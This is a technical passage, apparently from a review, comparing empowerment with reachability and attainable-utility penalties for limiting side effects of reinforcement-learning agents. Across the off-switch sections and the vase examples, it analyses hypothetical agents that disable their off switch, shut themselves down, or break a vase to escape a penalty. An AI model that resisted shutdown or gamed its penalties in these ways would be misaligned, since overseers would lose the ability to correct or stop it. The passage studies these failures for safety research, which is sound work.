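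Finally, Amodei and colleagues object that the agent could destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. In the ten-square room, breaking the vase lowers the penalty by one bit at every later step. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that saves the robot up to 100 points, twice what it earned for reaching its destination in the earlier example, so it would go out of its way to break the vase.

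The same agent would let a vase fall off a conveyor belt. If its task were to rescue the vase, it would collect the reward and then smash the vase. It would leave a customer's sushi alone, because once the customer has eaten it, the agent has one less thing to move around. It would also allow people to switch it off, but it might switch itself off, because its empowerment would then be zero. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down.

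They also object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They give no example, but a fixed horizon can cause this sensitivity. If engineers replace the command "walk to the door" with ten separate moves, a five-step calculation no longer counts reaching the door as an option, although the robot can still do everything it could before.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of toy environments for testing safe behaviour, suggested minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. One version would measure how much information the agent's actions carry about the change in the "value" of the state:

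$$I\big(A^n;\; V(S_{t+n}) - V(s) \mid S_t = s\big)$$

Suppose $V$ is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. Walking around an empty room does not change $V$, so it adds no destructive empowerment. An agent within reach of the vase can control whether $V$ falls to 0, which gives it up to 1 bit of destructive empowerment. Penalizing destructive empowerment would encourage the agent to stay out of reach of the vase.

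Leike and colleagues left the details to later research, and the formula has two problems. First, someone has to supply $V$, which comes close to listing what matters. Second, the agent can no longer change $V$ once it has broken the vase, so breaking the vase still ends the penalty. A working version would have to penalise destroying things as well as being able to destroy them.

### Rewarding the level

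A level bonus gives the agent a reason to protect the vase, because breaking it would reduce the bonus by one bit at every later step. Most empowerment research uses this kind of reward.

A problem arises when something other than the agent reduces its options. While the sushi is on the conveyor belt, the agent could leave the dish in many places. After the customer has eaten it, those outcomes are gone. The agent therefore gets more reward by taking the dish off the belt, which is the interference described earlier. The formula has no baseline, so a loss the agent caused counts the same as one that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues expected that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but encourage interference, and they did not know how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid the interference.

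The off switch is a more serious case. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care (2025)* explains that actions in a terminal state have no effect on later states, so empowerment there is zero. Agents that seek empowerment should therefore avoid terminal states and any course of action that reduces their future options. A person walking towards the off switch threatens an agent's empowerment, as the zombies did in Ji and colleagues' tests.

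A large bonus can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Suppose that reaching the goal adds 50 points and ends the episode, while each step subtracts 1 point. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that wanders around the room forever collects a discounted total of about 330 points, which is more than it would get by reaching the goal.

### Measuring empowerment against a baseline

The loss penalty and the change penalty belong to a family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

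$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over sources of value, $V_x$ is the value of a state according to that source, and $w_x$ is its weight. The function $f$ either counts only losses, $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, or counts all changes, $f(d) = |d|$. Relative reachability has one source of value for every state, and attainable utility has one for every auxiliary reward. An empowerment penalty has a single source, with $V = \mathcal{E}$.

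In the vase example, both penalties work as intended. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty for the lost bit applies once, so any $\beta$ above 2 makes the detour worthwhile.

To penalise delayed effects, one can replace the empowerment of each state with an average over an inaction rollout, the future in which the agent does nothing more:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{roll}}(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathcal{E}\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

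This is Krakovna and colleagues' rollout formula with empowerment as the value. If the robot puts the vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the loss is $0.99^2$, or 0.98 bits, and the robot is penalized when it puts the vase down.

Comparing amounts of empowerment has an advantage in chaotic environments, where small disturbances have large consequences. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost anything an agent does in such an environment leads to a state very unlike the baseline. Walking across a field, for example, may eventually change the weather. Penalizing these differences can stop the agent from doing anything, and reducing the penalty's weight may allow real damage. A penalty based on empowerment is less prone to this problem, because the agent may have just as many options in one kind of weather as in another. For the same reason, however, the agent can replace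 one option with another without being penalized.

### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in experiments with penalties based on unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They did not test empowerment, so their results apply to an empowerment penalty only to the extent that it shares the structure of the penalties they tested.

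Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and reported results for the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent.

The conveyor-belt tasks were those described earlier, in which an agent passes a customer's sushi or earns a reward for rescuing a vase. In the Box task, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can push it back. In the off-switch task, the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch. Relative reachability and attainable utility led to this behaviour:

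| Task | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the dish alone |
| Vase | Rescues the vase | Usually puts it back afterwards | Rescues the vase |
| Box | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route |
| Off switch | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it if only losses count | Not tested |

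In the Sushi task, using a penalty with the starting-state baseline was worse than using no penalty. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and this baseline scored 0. An empowerment penalty should fail in the same way, because the agent has fewer options after the customer has eaten than it had at the start. The inaction baseline should remove the problem for empowerment too.

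The two empowerment penalties give different results in the Vase task. In the inaction baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so rescuing it leaves the agent with about one bit more empowerment than in the baseline. The loss penalty doesn't count this gain, but the change penalty applies at every step until the agent puts the vase back. The experiments showed a similar pattern for relative reachability without discounting, where the agent kept the vase safe when only losses counted but put it back when all changes counted.

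With discounting, agents using relative reachability put the vase back even when the penalty counted only losses of reachability. The discounted measure also penalises reversible changes, because they can make some states slower to reach. A short horizon could create a similar problem for empowerment, since it leaves out any state beyond that horizon.

In the Box task, unreachability failed with every baseline because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in either direction. Relative reachability and attainable utility succeeded because a box in the corner leaves the agent fewer options than a box it can still move. Empowerment should also be lower with the box in the corner, where the agent can reach fewer states, if the horizon is long enough to cover the whole room.

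### Accepting shutdown

In the off-switch task, people shut the agent down if it does nothing, so its empowerment in the baseline world falls to zero. An agent that disables the switch has more empowerment than the baseline. The loss penalty doesn't include this difference, but the change penalty includes all of it. For the robot in the ten-square room, the change penalty would be 4.3 bits, more than four times the penalty for breaking the vase.

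The gridworld results fit this reasoning. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. Turner and colleagues found the same difference in their tests of attainable utility. The two studies' results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty was too large for the agent to finish any task.

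A penalty that counts all changes can still be too small if it compares outcomes only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their default $\gamma$ of 0.996, disabling the off-switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives a difference of 250. Empowerment has the same weakness, because after one idle step the agent can still disable the switch and keep nearly all its options, so its empowerment has barely changed. An inaction rollout captures the full difference by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing until it is shut down.

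The change penalty protects the off switch only if the baseline world includes the shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their off-switch result does not hold in the version from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent's path to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that prevents this. In the baseline world, the agent does nothing, so it never reaches the square and keeps its options. Compared with that baseline, a frozen agent has lost all its empowerment, so both the loss penalty and the change penalty would give it another reason to press the button.

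The change penalty can also discourage useful work, because such work often increases what an agent can do. If the robot opens a door to a second room of ten squares, it can reach 40 states instead of 20. Its empowerment rises by one bit, so the penalty is the same as for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues mention this drawback for reachability and attainable utility, where penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes.

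Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can spill coffee without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. A penalty on any change in empowerment would also apply each time the agent steered safely round a bend, because a crash would have left it with almost no empowerment. A penalty only on losses of empowerment would not apply to safe driving, but it would permit any damage that left the agent with more options than a crash.

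One proposed way to stop the agent from putting the vase back is to keep rewarding it for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid being shut down, because the reward would stop. Penalizing losses of empowerment would not counter that incentive.

### Experiments with empowerment itself

No one appears to have published a test of an empowerment penalty on Sushi, Vase, Box, SafeLife or any other standard side-effect task. A few experiments have used empowerment to improve safety, but only the safety of the agent itself.

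Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated ball a choice between two tunnels, using a level bonus. They call a state safe when the agent can still reach many different futures from it, because the agent can then act to prevent a bad one. The tunnels were 10 units long, and the ball could move at most half a unit in each direction per step. A ball in the middle of a tunnel could not get out within the five-step horizon, so its empowerment was low. The results are drawings of the routes that agents took at different values of $\beta$, without accident rates. A ball that hit a wall only moved back to the nearest free spot, so there was little to count as an accident.

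Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, went further and measured crashes. Their agents moved through continuous space without noise, where empowerment is infinite. They imagined adding the same small amount of noise everywhere, which makes empowerment equal to the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach, minus a constant. Dropping the constant leaves a number they can use in the reward:

$$r(x) = r_d(x)\,\ln\big(c \cdot \text{Vol}(x)\big)$$

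Here $r_d$ is the task reward, which rises towards 1 as the agent nears its target. $\text{Vol}(x)$ is the volume the agent can reach from state $x$ within a fixed time without a collision. The reward is negative whenever this volume is below $1/c$, so a smaller constant $c$ requires more caution. The threshold is 2 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.1 for $c = 10$.

To estimate the volume for a simulated drone, they ran 150 possible one-second flights from its current state, drew a boundary around the end points, and subtracted the regions where flights ended in a collision. The calculation takes speed into account, so a drone flying fast towards a wall has less empowerment than one hovering in the same place.

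They tested the trained drones on 100 maps with an obstacle of varying width and position. The drone trained on the task reward alone succeeded on 82% of them. With $c = 10$, 1 and 0.5, the success rates were 89%, 92% and 99%. The most cautious drone took 7.6 seconds on average to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.6 for the drone trained on the task reward alone. It also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of a wall.

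The improvement is large, but the comparison drone was a weak baseline. It received no penalty for crashing and could learn to avoid crashes only because they ended the episode. Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other safety methods, and they list significance tests, ablation studies and trials on real hardware as future work.

The calculation in the drone test also included only the drone's own position. If the drone had been able to push a vase out of its way without crashing, the vase's condition would not have been part of the calculation. Pushing the vase aside would even have increased the volume the drone could reach, and so its reward.

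Rifel's 2025 abstract, *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using empowerment and related measures as safety filters while a robot is running. The robot would be penalized for moving into states with low empowerment, from which it probably could not recover. Rifel plans to start with a pendulum and then move to a robot that picks up and places objects in a workspace with no-go zones. The experiments would vary the weight of the penalty and record collisions, recoveries, task success and the amount of training needed. They would also test whether it helps to start training with a high penalty and lower it later. Rifel expects fewer safety violations and slower learning at higher weights, but the abstract reports no data.

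## Where empowerment and reachability disagree

When an agent loses options, its empowerment falls and its relative reachability penalty rises. In simple worlds, empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach, while relative reachability compares those states one by one, so the same action can look harmful by one measure and not by the other.

### Two ways to count the same states

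Salge and colleagues show that an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach, provided the world is discrete and deterministic and the agent can stay where it is.

Let $B$ be the set of states the agent could reach from the baseline, and $C$ the set it can reach from where it is now. The loss of empowerment and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty are then

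$$\max\big(\log_2|B| - \log_2|C|,\; 0\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|B \setminus C|}{|S|}$$

where $B \setminus C$ contains the states that are in $B$ but not in $C$. The empowerment formula uses only the sizes of the two sets, so it makes no difference which states they contain.

### Replacing one option with another

Suppose a sushi restaurant has 16 states, since the dish can be uneaten or eaten, the vase whole or broken, the lamp on or off, and the robot on either side of the counter. If the robot does nothing, the customer eats the dish. The robot can still break the vase, switch the lamp and walk round the counter, so eight states remain reachable.

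Now suppose the robot takes the dish off the conveyor belt and puts the vase there instead, and the vase falls off the end and breaks. The robot can still give the dish back, switch the lamp and walk round the counter, so it can reach eight states. Only four of these were reachable before, the ones in which the dish is eaten and the vase is broken. Empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, so its penalty is zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/16, for the four states in which the customer has eaten and the vase is whole.

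Krakovna and colleagues used this swap to argue that penalising a loss of empowerment would miss some side effects. The penalty can also encourage interference. If the robot breaks the vase and leaves the dish alone, it can reach only four states and loses one bit of empowerment. Taking the customer's dish restores that bit, so a robot that is going to break the vase anyway can avoid the penalty by also leaving the customer without a meal.

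The appendix to their paper gives a smaller example of the same disagreement, in which the world contains only two vases. Suppose one vase is broken in the baseline, but the agent has broken the other one instead. The agent can reach two states in either case, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both. The relative reachability penalty is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the baseline's vase is broken.

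Such swaps cannot happen in a deterministic world that changes only when the agent acts, if the horizon is unlimited. Any state the agent can reach after an action was already reachable before it, because the agent could have taken that action first. The agent can therefore lose states but never gain any, and every loss lowers its empowerment. In such a world the two measures penalize the same actions and differ only in the size of the penalty. A swap requires something else that changes the world, such as a conveyor belt, or a horizon too short to include every reachable state.

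### The size of a loss

An agent that goes from 1,024 reachable states to 512 loses one bit of empowerment, and so does an agent that goes from 4 to 2. In the same world, relative reachability gives a penalty 256 times as large for the first loss, because it counts 512 lost states instead of 2.

Whether empowerment or reachability gives the better answer depends on what the states are. Ten independent two-position switches have 1,024 combined settings, and two switches have 4. Breaking one switch halves the number of settings in both cases, so empowerment falls by one bit. The number of reachable settings falls by 512 in the first case and by 2 in the second, but that factor of 256 comes only from counting combinations, so one bit per switch seems right. If the states are rooms that the agent can visit, however, locking 512 rooms out of 1,024 closes off much more of the world than locking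 2 out of 4, and empowerment gives both the same penalty.

The difference matters most when a task requires some destruction. Suppose a cook has ten eggs, needs nine for an omelette worth 50 points, and loses 1 point for each step. Under relative reachability, breaking the first egg puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is half the weight $\beta$. Each further egg adds half as much as the one before, for a total of $0.998\beta$ after nine eggs. The omelette is worth making only if $\beta$ is at most about 50. Even then, the penalty for the tenth egg is less than 0.05 points, so the cook would break it to save a single step. Under an empowerment penalty, each broken egg removes one bit, for a penalty of $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the penalty is 27 points for the nine necessary eggs and 3 for the tenth, so the cook would take a two-step detour to avoid breaking the tenth.

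### Noise and a limited horizon

An agent that can keep trying loses no undiscounted reachability when its actions become unreliable. If a robot damages a light switch so that it misfires 10% of the time, the robot can still press it until the lamp is in the right state, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. With a discount factor of $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of the other setting falls only from 0.990 to 0.989. One-step empowerment, however, falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. One-step empowerment is the better guide when a failed attempt does harm, as it would with the controls of a crane. When the agent can safely check the result and try again, a closed-loop calculation of empowerment over several steps would bring the two measures closer.

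With a short horizon, empowerment also depends on where the agent is. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment in Taxi, a standard 500-state test world in which a taxi carries passengers around a 5 by 5 grid and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The values they plotted ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 bits, or from about 5 to 16 effective states. They were generally low in the corners and high in the centre, and they rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had an extra way to affect the world. The difference between the highest and lowest values is 1.7 bits, more than the one bit a robot loses by breaking a vase. But a taxi in a corner can drive out again, so undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty for going there.

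A longer fixed horizon does not always help. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so the value never converges as the horizon grows. This could happen to an agent that must keep moving between a central hall and four surrounding rooms. Starting from the hall, it has 2 bits of empowerment over an odd number of steps, because it can end in any of the four rooms, and none over an even number, because it always ends back in the hall. The definition that Ji and colleagues use has a random stopping time, which removes this alternation by averaging over odd and even times.

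Turner, Smith and colleagues also compare two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens on the way. Suppose a building has two corridors, each leading to the same two rooms. An agent at the entrance can choose either corridor and then either room. If someone blocks doors so that each corridor leads to a different single room, the agent still has two possible positions after one step and two after two steps. Its empowerment stays at 1 bit for both horizons, but the number of routes falls from four to two. Undiscounted relative reachability does not detect this loss either if the states record only the agent's position, because the agent can still reach both corridors and both rooms. Turner, Smith and colleagues suggest measuring the information that actions carry into the whole trajectory. This would count the lost routes,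 but it would also count two routes as different options when they end in the same place and nobody cares which one the agent took.

### Empowerment as a radius

Early researchers hoped that even a short horizon would reveal something about the whole world. According to Salge and colleagues, Tom Anthony and colleagues found that in a box-pushing world and in random networks, empowerment correlated with closeness centrality, a measure of how near a state is to all others. The correlation broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, and Salge and colleagues did not establish when it would hold.

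Ji and colleagues gave a general answer in October 2026, using a different idea of distance. Each policy that the agent could follow from a starting state $s_0$ leads to a probability distribution over the states where it might be at the random stopping time. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ be the set of all these distributions. Their theorem is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

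Suppose someone has to forecast where the agent will end up without knowing its policy. The forecast is $q$, and if the agent follows the policy that leads to $p$, the KL divergence measures the forecast's error in bits. The best forecast has the smallest worst-case error. Geometrically, it is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every distribution the agent can bring about, and potential empowerment is the ball's radius.

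If an agent can go directly to any of eight states, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/8. Whichever state the agent chooses, the forecast is wrong by $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The radius therefore equals the logarithm of the number of states, apart from a small correction for the random stopping time. With probability $1-\gamma$, the process stops before the agent has left, so the agent's position contains no information about its choice. Ji and colleagues show that $K$ destinations, each one step away, give $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, which is 2.97 for eight destinations and $\gamma = 0.99$.

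The theorem also shows that every skill in the best set lies at exactly this distance from the centre. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm likewise makes $d$ equal for all the actions it uses.

An empowerment penalty misses the swap in the restaurant because it compares only the radii of the balls. In the baseline, the ball's centre is a uniform distribution over the eight states in which the customer has eaten. After the swap, the centre is a uniform distribution over the eight states in which the vase is broken. The radius is 3 bits in both cases.

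### Keys, doorways and central states

The same paper interprets empowerment as time saved. Suppose an agent starts from $s_0$ again and again, carries out a skill until the random stopping time, and counts how many runs it needs before one ends in a particular state $s_+$. Let $H(s_0 \to s_+)$ be this number when the agent draws a new skill at random for each run, and $H(s_0 \to s_+ \mid z)$ the number when it always uses skill $z$. Ji and colleagues prove that

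$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+)] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+ \mid z)]\Big]$$

The outer average runs over skills and the states where they end. With eight destinations and a reliable skill for each, an agent choosing at random needs eight runs on average to hit a given destination, while an agent that commits to the right skill needs only one. That is a factor of eight fewer runs, or 3 bits. The lemma counts complete runs from the same starting state, not steps of travel. Ji and colleagues define a separate version of empowerment to measure time along a single continuous trajectory. In that version, the agent draws a new skill wherever the last one stopped.

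They tested these ideas in small grids with known rules. For each starting state, they searched for policies in 500 or 1,000 random directions and used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the best mixture of those policies. The results are lower bounds because the search could miss some policies. In an open 5-by-5 grid, empowerment was highest in the middle.

In another 5 by 5 grid, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and could enter some areas only while holding the key. An agent seeking potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. The middle square is just as central without the key, but the agent has fewer possible futures there. If the agent destroyed the key, both empowerment and relative reachability would reflect the loss.

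The doorway test used an 8 by 8 grid with a wall across it. The wall's opening was in the centre in one version and in a corner in the other. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an average horizon of 19 steps, empowerment was highest at the opening in both versions. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an average horizon of one step, it was highest at the opening in the first version but in the middle of each half of the room in the second. From a doorway, going left soon leads to a very different place from going right, so the choice of skill has a large effect on where the agent ends up.

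A central state is therefore a good place to wait for an unknown task, but leaving it is not a side effect. Suppose a robot has to leave a doorway to work in a corner, and the penalty compares each step with standing still. Every step that lowers the robot's empowerment adds to the penalty, even though the robot can walk back and nothing has broken. For option preservation, the important change is the one that remains after the robot returns. A designer could isolate that change by comparing empowerment at the same position before and after the action, or by using a horizon long enough to make position irrelevant. The first method requires a way to separate the robot's position from the rest of the state, and the second makes the estimate harder to compute.

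### Keeping track of which states are lost

A more ambitious repair would compare whole distributions of future states instead of their radii. For example, one could measure how far the centre of the ball has moved, using the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the restaurant, where the robot can reach eight states if it does nothing, this gives the following results:

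| What the robot does | States it can reach | Loss of empowerment | Relative reachability | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 4 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the vase and keeps the dish | 8 | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the dish, leaves the vase whole | 16 | 0 bits | 0 | 0.5 |

This repair, the distance between centres, detects the swap but doesn't distinguish losses from gains. The distance is just as large when the robot only gains options, because probabilities have to add up to 1, and spreading them over more states leaves less for each of the old ones.

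One could avoid that by measuring, for each distribution the agent could have brought about from the baseline, how close it can still get to that distribution, and using the largest gap as the penalty. Gains would no longer affect the penalty. But a single lost state would produce the maximum penalty, so breaking a second vase would add nothing to it. Relative reachability was designed to solve this problem.

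Another possibility is to keep the logarithm but count only the baseline's states:

$$\log_2 \frac{|B|}{|B \cap C|}$$

Here $B \cap C$ contains the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and still can. The penalty is one bit for breaking the vase, with or without the swap, and zero for keeping the dish. It equals the loss of empowerment whenever the agent has lost states and gained none, so each egg still carries the same penalty. However, the agent must know which states are in both sets, so one number per state is no longer enough. The penalty is also infinite if the sets have nothing in common.

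In large worlds, an agent can check only a representative sample of states, using policies it has learned for reaching them. Krakovna and colleagues came close to testing this fix with their future-task method. In the approximate version, they stored 100 states that the agent had visited and trained the network on ten of them at a time as goals.

The learned approximation worked, but less reliably than the exact calculation. In the Vase and Box tasks, agents caused no side effects with the exact method and averaged 0.12 and 0.22 per episode with the learned one, compared with 1 without the extra reward. In Soko-coin, an agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it cannot retrieve them. With two boxes, agents averaged 0.53 side effects with the learned method, 0 with the exact method and 2 without the extra reward. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of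 memory, while the learned one reduced the average from 3 to 1.04. In the Sushi task, agents using the learned method with an inaction baseline interfered with the dish an average of 0.05 times per episode.

If the penalty is computed from a sample of visited states, it cannot account for losing access to a state the agent has never seen. Poorly trained policies cause a similar problem, because if the agent cannot reach a state even from the baseline, losing access to it adds nothing to the penalty. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that training policies on distant goals made them worse at reaching nearby ones. Replacing some goals with random states from the dataset also made the policies' actions depend less on the goal. A reachability penalty needs goals from all over the state space, so this trade-off may be hard to avoid.

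With camera images, the agent may never reach exactly the same state twice. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version of reachability that gives partial credit, $e^{-\delta}$, for reaching a state at distance $\delta$ from the target. The designer has to choose how to measure distance. If the measure compares pixels, an image with a broken vase in the corner may be only 0.1 away from the same image with the vase whole. The agent then gets about 90% of the credit for a state it can no longer reach, and the penalty for breaking the vase nearly disappears.

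Estimating empowerment separately for each object would take less work and still preserve some information about which options the agent has. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control particular state variables and penalises them for changing others. In its MudWorld test, agents could not complete the task when their skills had been trained without this penalty. Stronger penalties generally improved performance, up to a point. Such skills could be used to estimate the agent's control over the dish and the vase separately, so that gaining control over one would not make up for losing control over the other. But someone would first have to divide the world into variables. The method would also miss a swap within one variable, for example if the robot could no longer put the vase on three of its shelves but could now use three others.

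None of these repairs distinguishes a valuable state from a worthless one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight in the relative reachability formula and learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty would reflect which options people want to keep, but it would now depend on their goals.

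## Where empowerment and attainable utility disagree

Empowerment measures how much an agent can bring about, and attainable utility measures how much reward it could earn. If the two always rose and fell together, a designer could use whichever was easier to estimate. Salge and colleagues proposed a similar link in their AI Empowerment Hypothesis, that seeking empowerment leads to behaviour that helps with many goals. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for worlds with finitely many states and give counterexamples that show how far the two measures can diverge.

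### A guarantee for random rewards

Suppose an agent has learned a set of skills that start from state $s_0$. Someone draws a reward function at random and tells the agent what it is. The agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward at the random stopping time. Its average best return is

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}\big[r(S_+) \mid s_0, z\big]\Big]$$

The theorem assumes that each state's reward is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over states. If $b$ is uniform, the variance equals the number of states. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in nats, between the skill and the state where the agent ends up. The theorem then gives

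$$J(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\, I \;\approx\; 0.5\, I$$

where $c$ is a constant of about 0.8. Each bit therefore guarantees an average best return of at least 0.34. The bound holds for any set of skills, and with the best set the information equals potential empowerment.

The variance keeps the result from depending on how finely someone describes the world. If the description also records whether a clock shows an odd or an even minute, every state splits in two. With a fixed variance, the independent rewards of the two halves would partly cancel out and returns would shrink. Doubling the variance prevents this.

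The proof compares each skill $z$ with picking a skill at random. Let $d_z$ be the standard deviation, over random rewards, of the gap between the two returns. Both returns average zero, so an agent that takes the better of the two gets half the absolute gap on average, which is $d_z/\sqrt{2\pi}$ if the gap is Gaussian. The best of all the skills does at least as well. Ji and colleagues show that the mutual information is at most $c$ times the root mean square of the $d_z$. Skills are easy to tell apart only if they lead to different outcomes, and random rewards then give them different returns.

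The guarantee is often far below the true value. If an agent can go reliably to any of $K$ destinations, and one ignores the starting state, the numbers are as follows:

| Destinations | Empowerment | Guaranteed average best return | Actual average best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.28 | 25.1 |

The gap widens partly because the theorem's rewards have more variance in worlds with more states. In Ji and colleagues' small experiments, the bound was most informative when the agent had firm control over a few outcomes.

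The inequality does not justify a penalty on lost empowerment. It guarantees that a state with many bits of empowerment offers valuable choices, but the penalty would need a guarantee that an agent that has lost bits has lost something valuable, which a lower bound does not imply.

### Fewer bits but a better return

The theorem also does not rank states. Suppose that from state A, the agent can choose either of two outcomes and reach it with certainty. From state B, it can aim at one of three outcomes, reaching its target 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

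In A, the agent takes the better of two random rewards, which averages 0.564. In B, aiming at the first outcome returns

$$0.8\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2 + 0.1\,r_3 = 0.7\,r_1 + 0.1\,(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)$$

The last term is the same whichever outcome the agent aims at, and it averages zero. The best of three random rewards averages 0.846, so the average best return in B is $0.7 \times 0.846 = 0.592$.

A has 1 bit of empowerment. B would have $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits if the agent never missed its chosen target, but the misses leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so its empowerment is 0.66 bits. A therefore has more empowerment, even though B has the higher average best return.

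The measures disagree because they respond differently to noise. By missing 20% of the time, the agent in B loses only 30% of the return it would get with perfect aim, but 58% of the information.

Ji and colleagues' example is similar, except that B hits its target 23 times out of 30, or about 77%. Their reversal depends on the variance rule, which gives the rewards a variance of 3 in B and 2 in A. With equal variances, A would score higher on both measures, with an average best return of 0.564 against 0.550. At a hit rate of 80%, B has the higher average best return under either rule. With equal variances, the two measures disagree for any hit rate between about 78% and 90%. Near the top of that range, B's average best return is a quarter higher than A's.

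A robot that replaces a slightly unreliable three-way valve with a reliable two-way one may gain empowerment while its average best return falls. In that case, a penalty for losing empowerment would not apply.

### Smooth rewards and unequal stakes

In a continuous world, the guarantee fails completely. The robot hand that can stop at 1,024 distinguishable points within a millimetre has 9.9 bits of empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that if rewards change by at most 1 per metre and all the points lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of some centre, the returns of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon$ of half a millimetre, the difference is less than 0.001. A sensor upgrade that doubled the number of distinguishable points would add about one bit of empowerment, as much as the robot in the ten-square room loses by breaking the vase.

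The attainable utility penalty also depends on the sensor's resolution unless its auxiliary rewards are smooth. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, every state had its own independent random reward. With such rewards, two points a micrometre apart would differ in value as much as two different rooms.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is equally likely to need any state. Ji and colleagues show that if some directions of reward vary more than others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction that varies least, and disappears if that is zero. For any number of skills $K$, they construct a world with $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits of empowerment in which every skill earns the same return, because the reward varies only in ways the skills do not affect. A robot might control ten lamps in 1,024 combinations while the people in the building care only about the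 heating, which it cannot change. The button that cuts power to a million houses is the opposite case, since it provides only one bit of empowerment but the stakes are very high.

A designer who knows which outcomes matter can include auxiliary rewards for them, such as one for keeping the houses supplied. Empowerment lets the designer express this knowledge only by choosing which variables to count.

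### Comparing before averaging

So far we have compared empowerment with an *average* best return. The attainable utility penalty takes the difference for each reward separately before adding up the results. This matters more than whether the unit is bits or rewards.

Suppose a sliding door is about to close. If a delivery robot stays where it is, it can deliver to the kitchen or the bedroom once the door closes. If it slips through, it can deliver only to the garage or the cellar. Its empowerment is 1 bit either way. With independent standard normal rewards for the four rooms, its average best return is also 0.564 either way.

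For any particular reward function, however, the best return usually changes. The absolute difference between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. Here the larger one is the best reward among all four rooms, which averages 1.029, so the average change is

$$2 \times 1.029 - 2 \times 0.564 = 0.93$$

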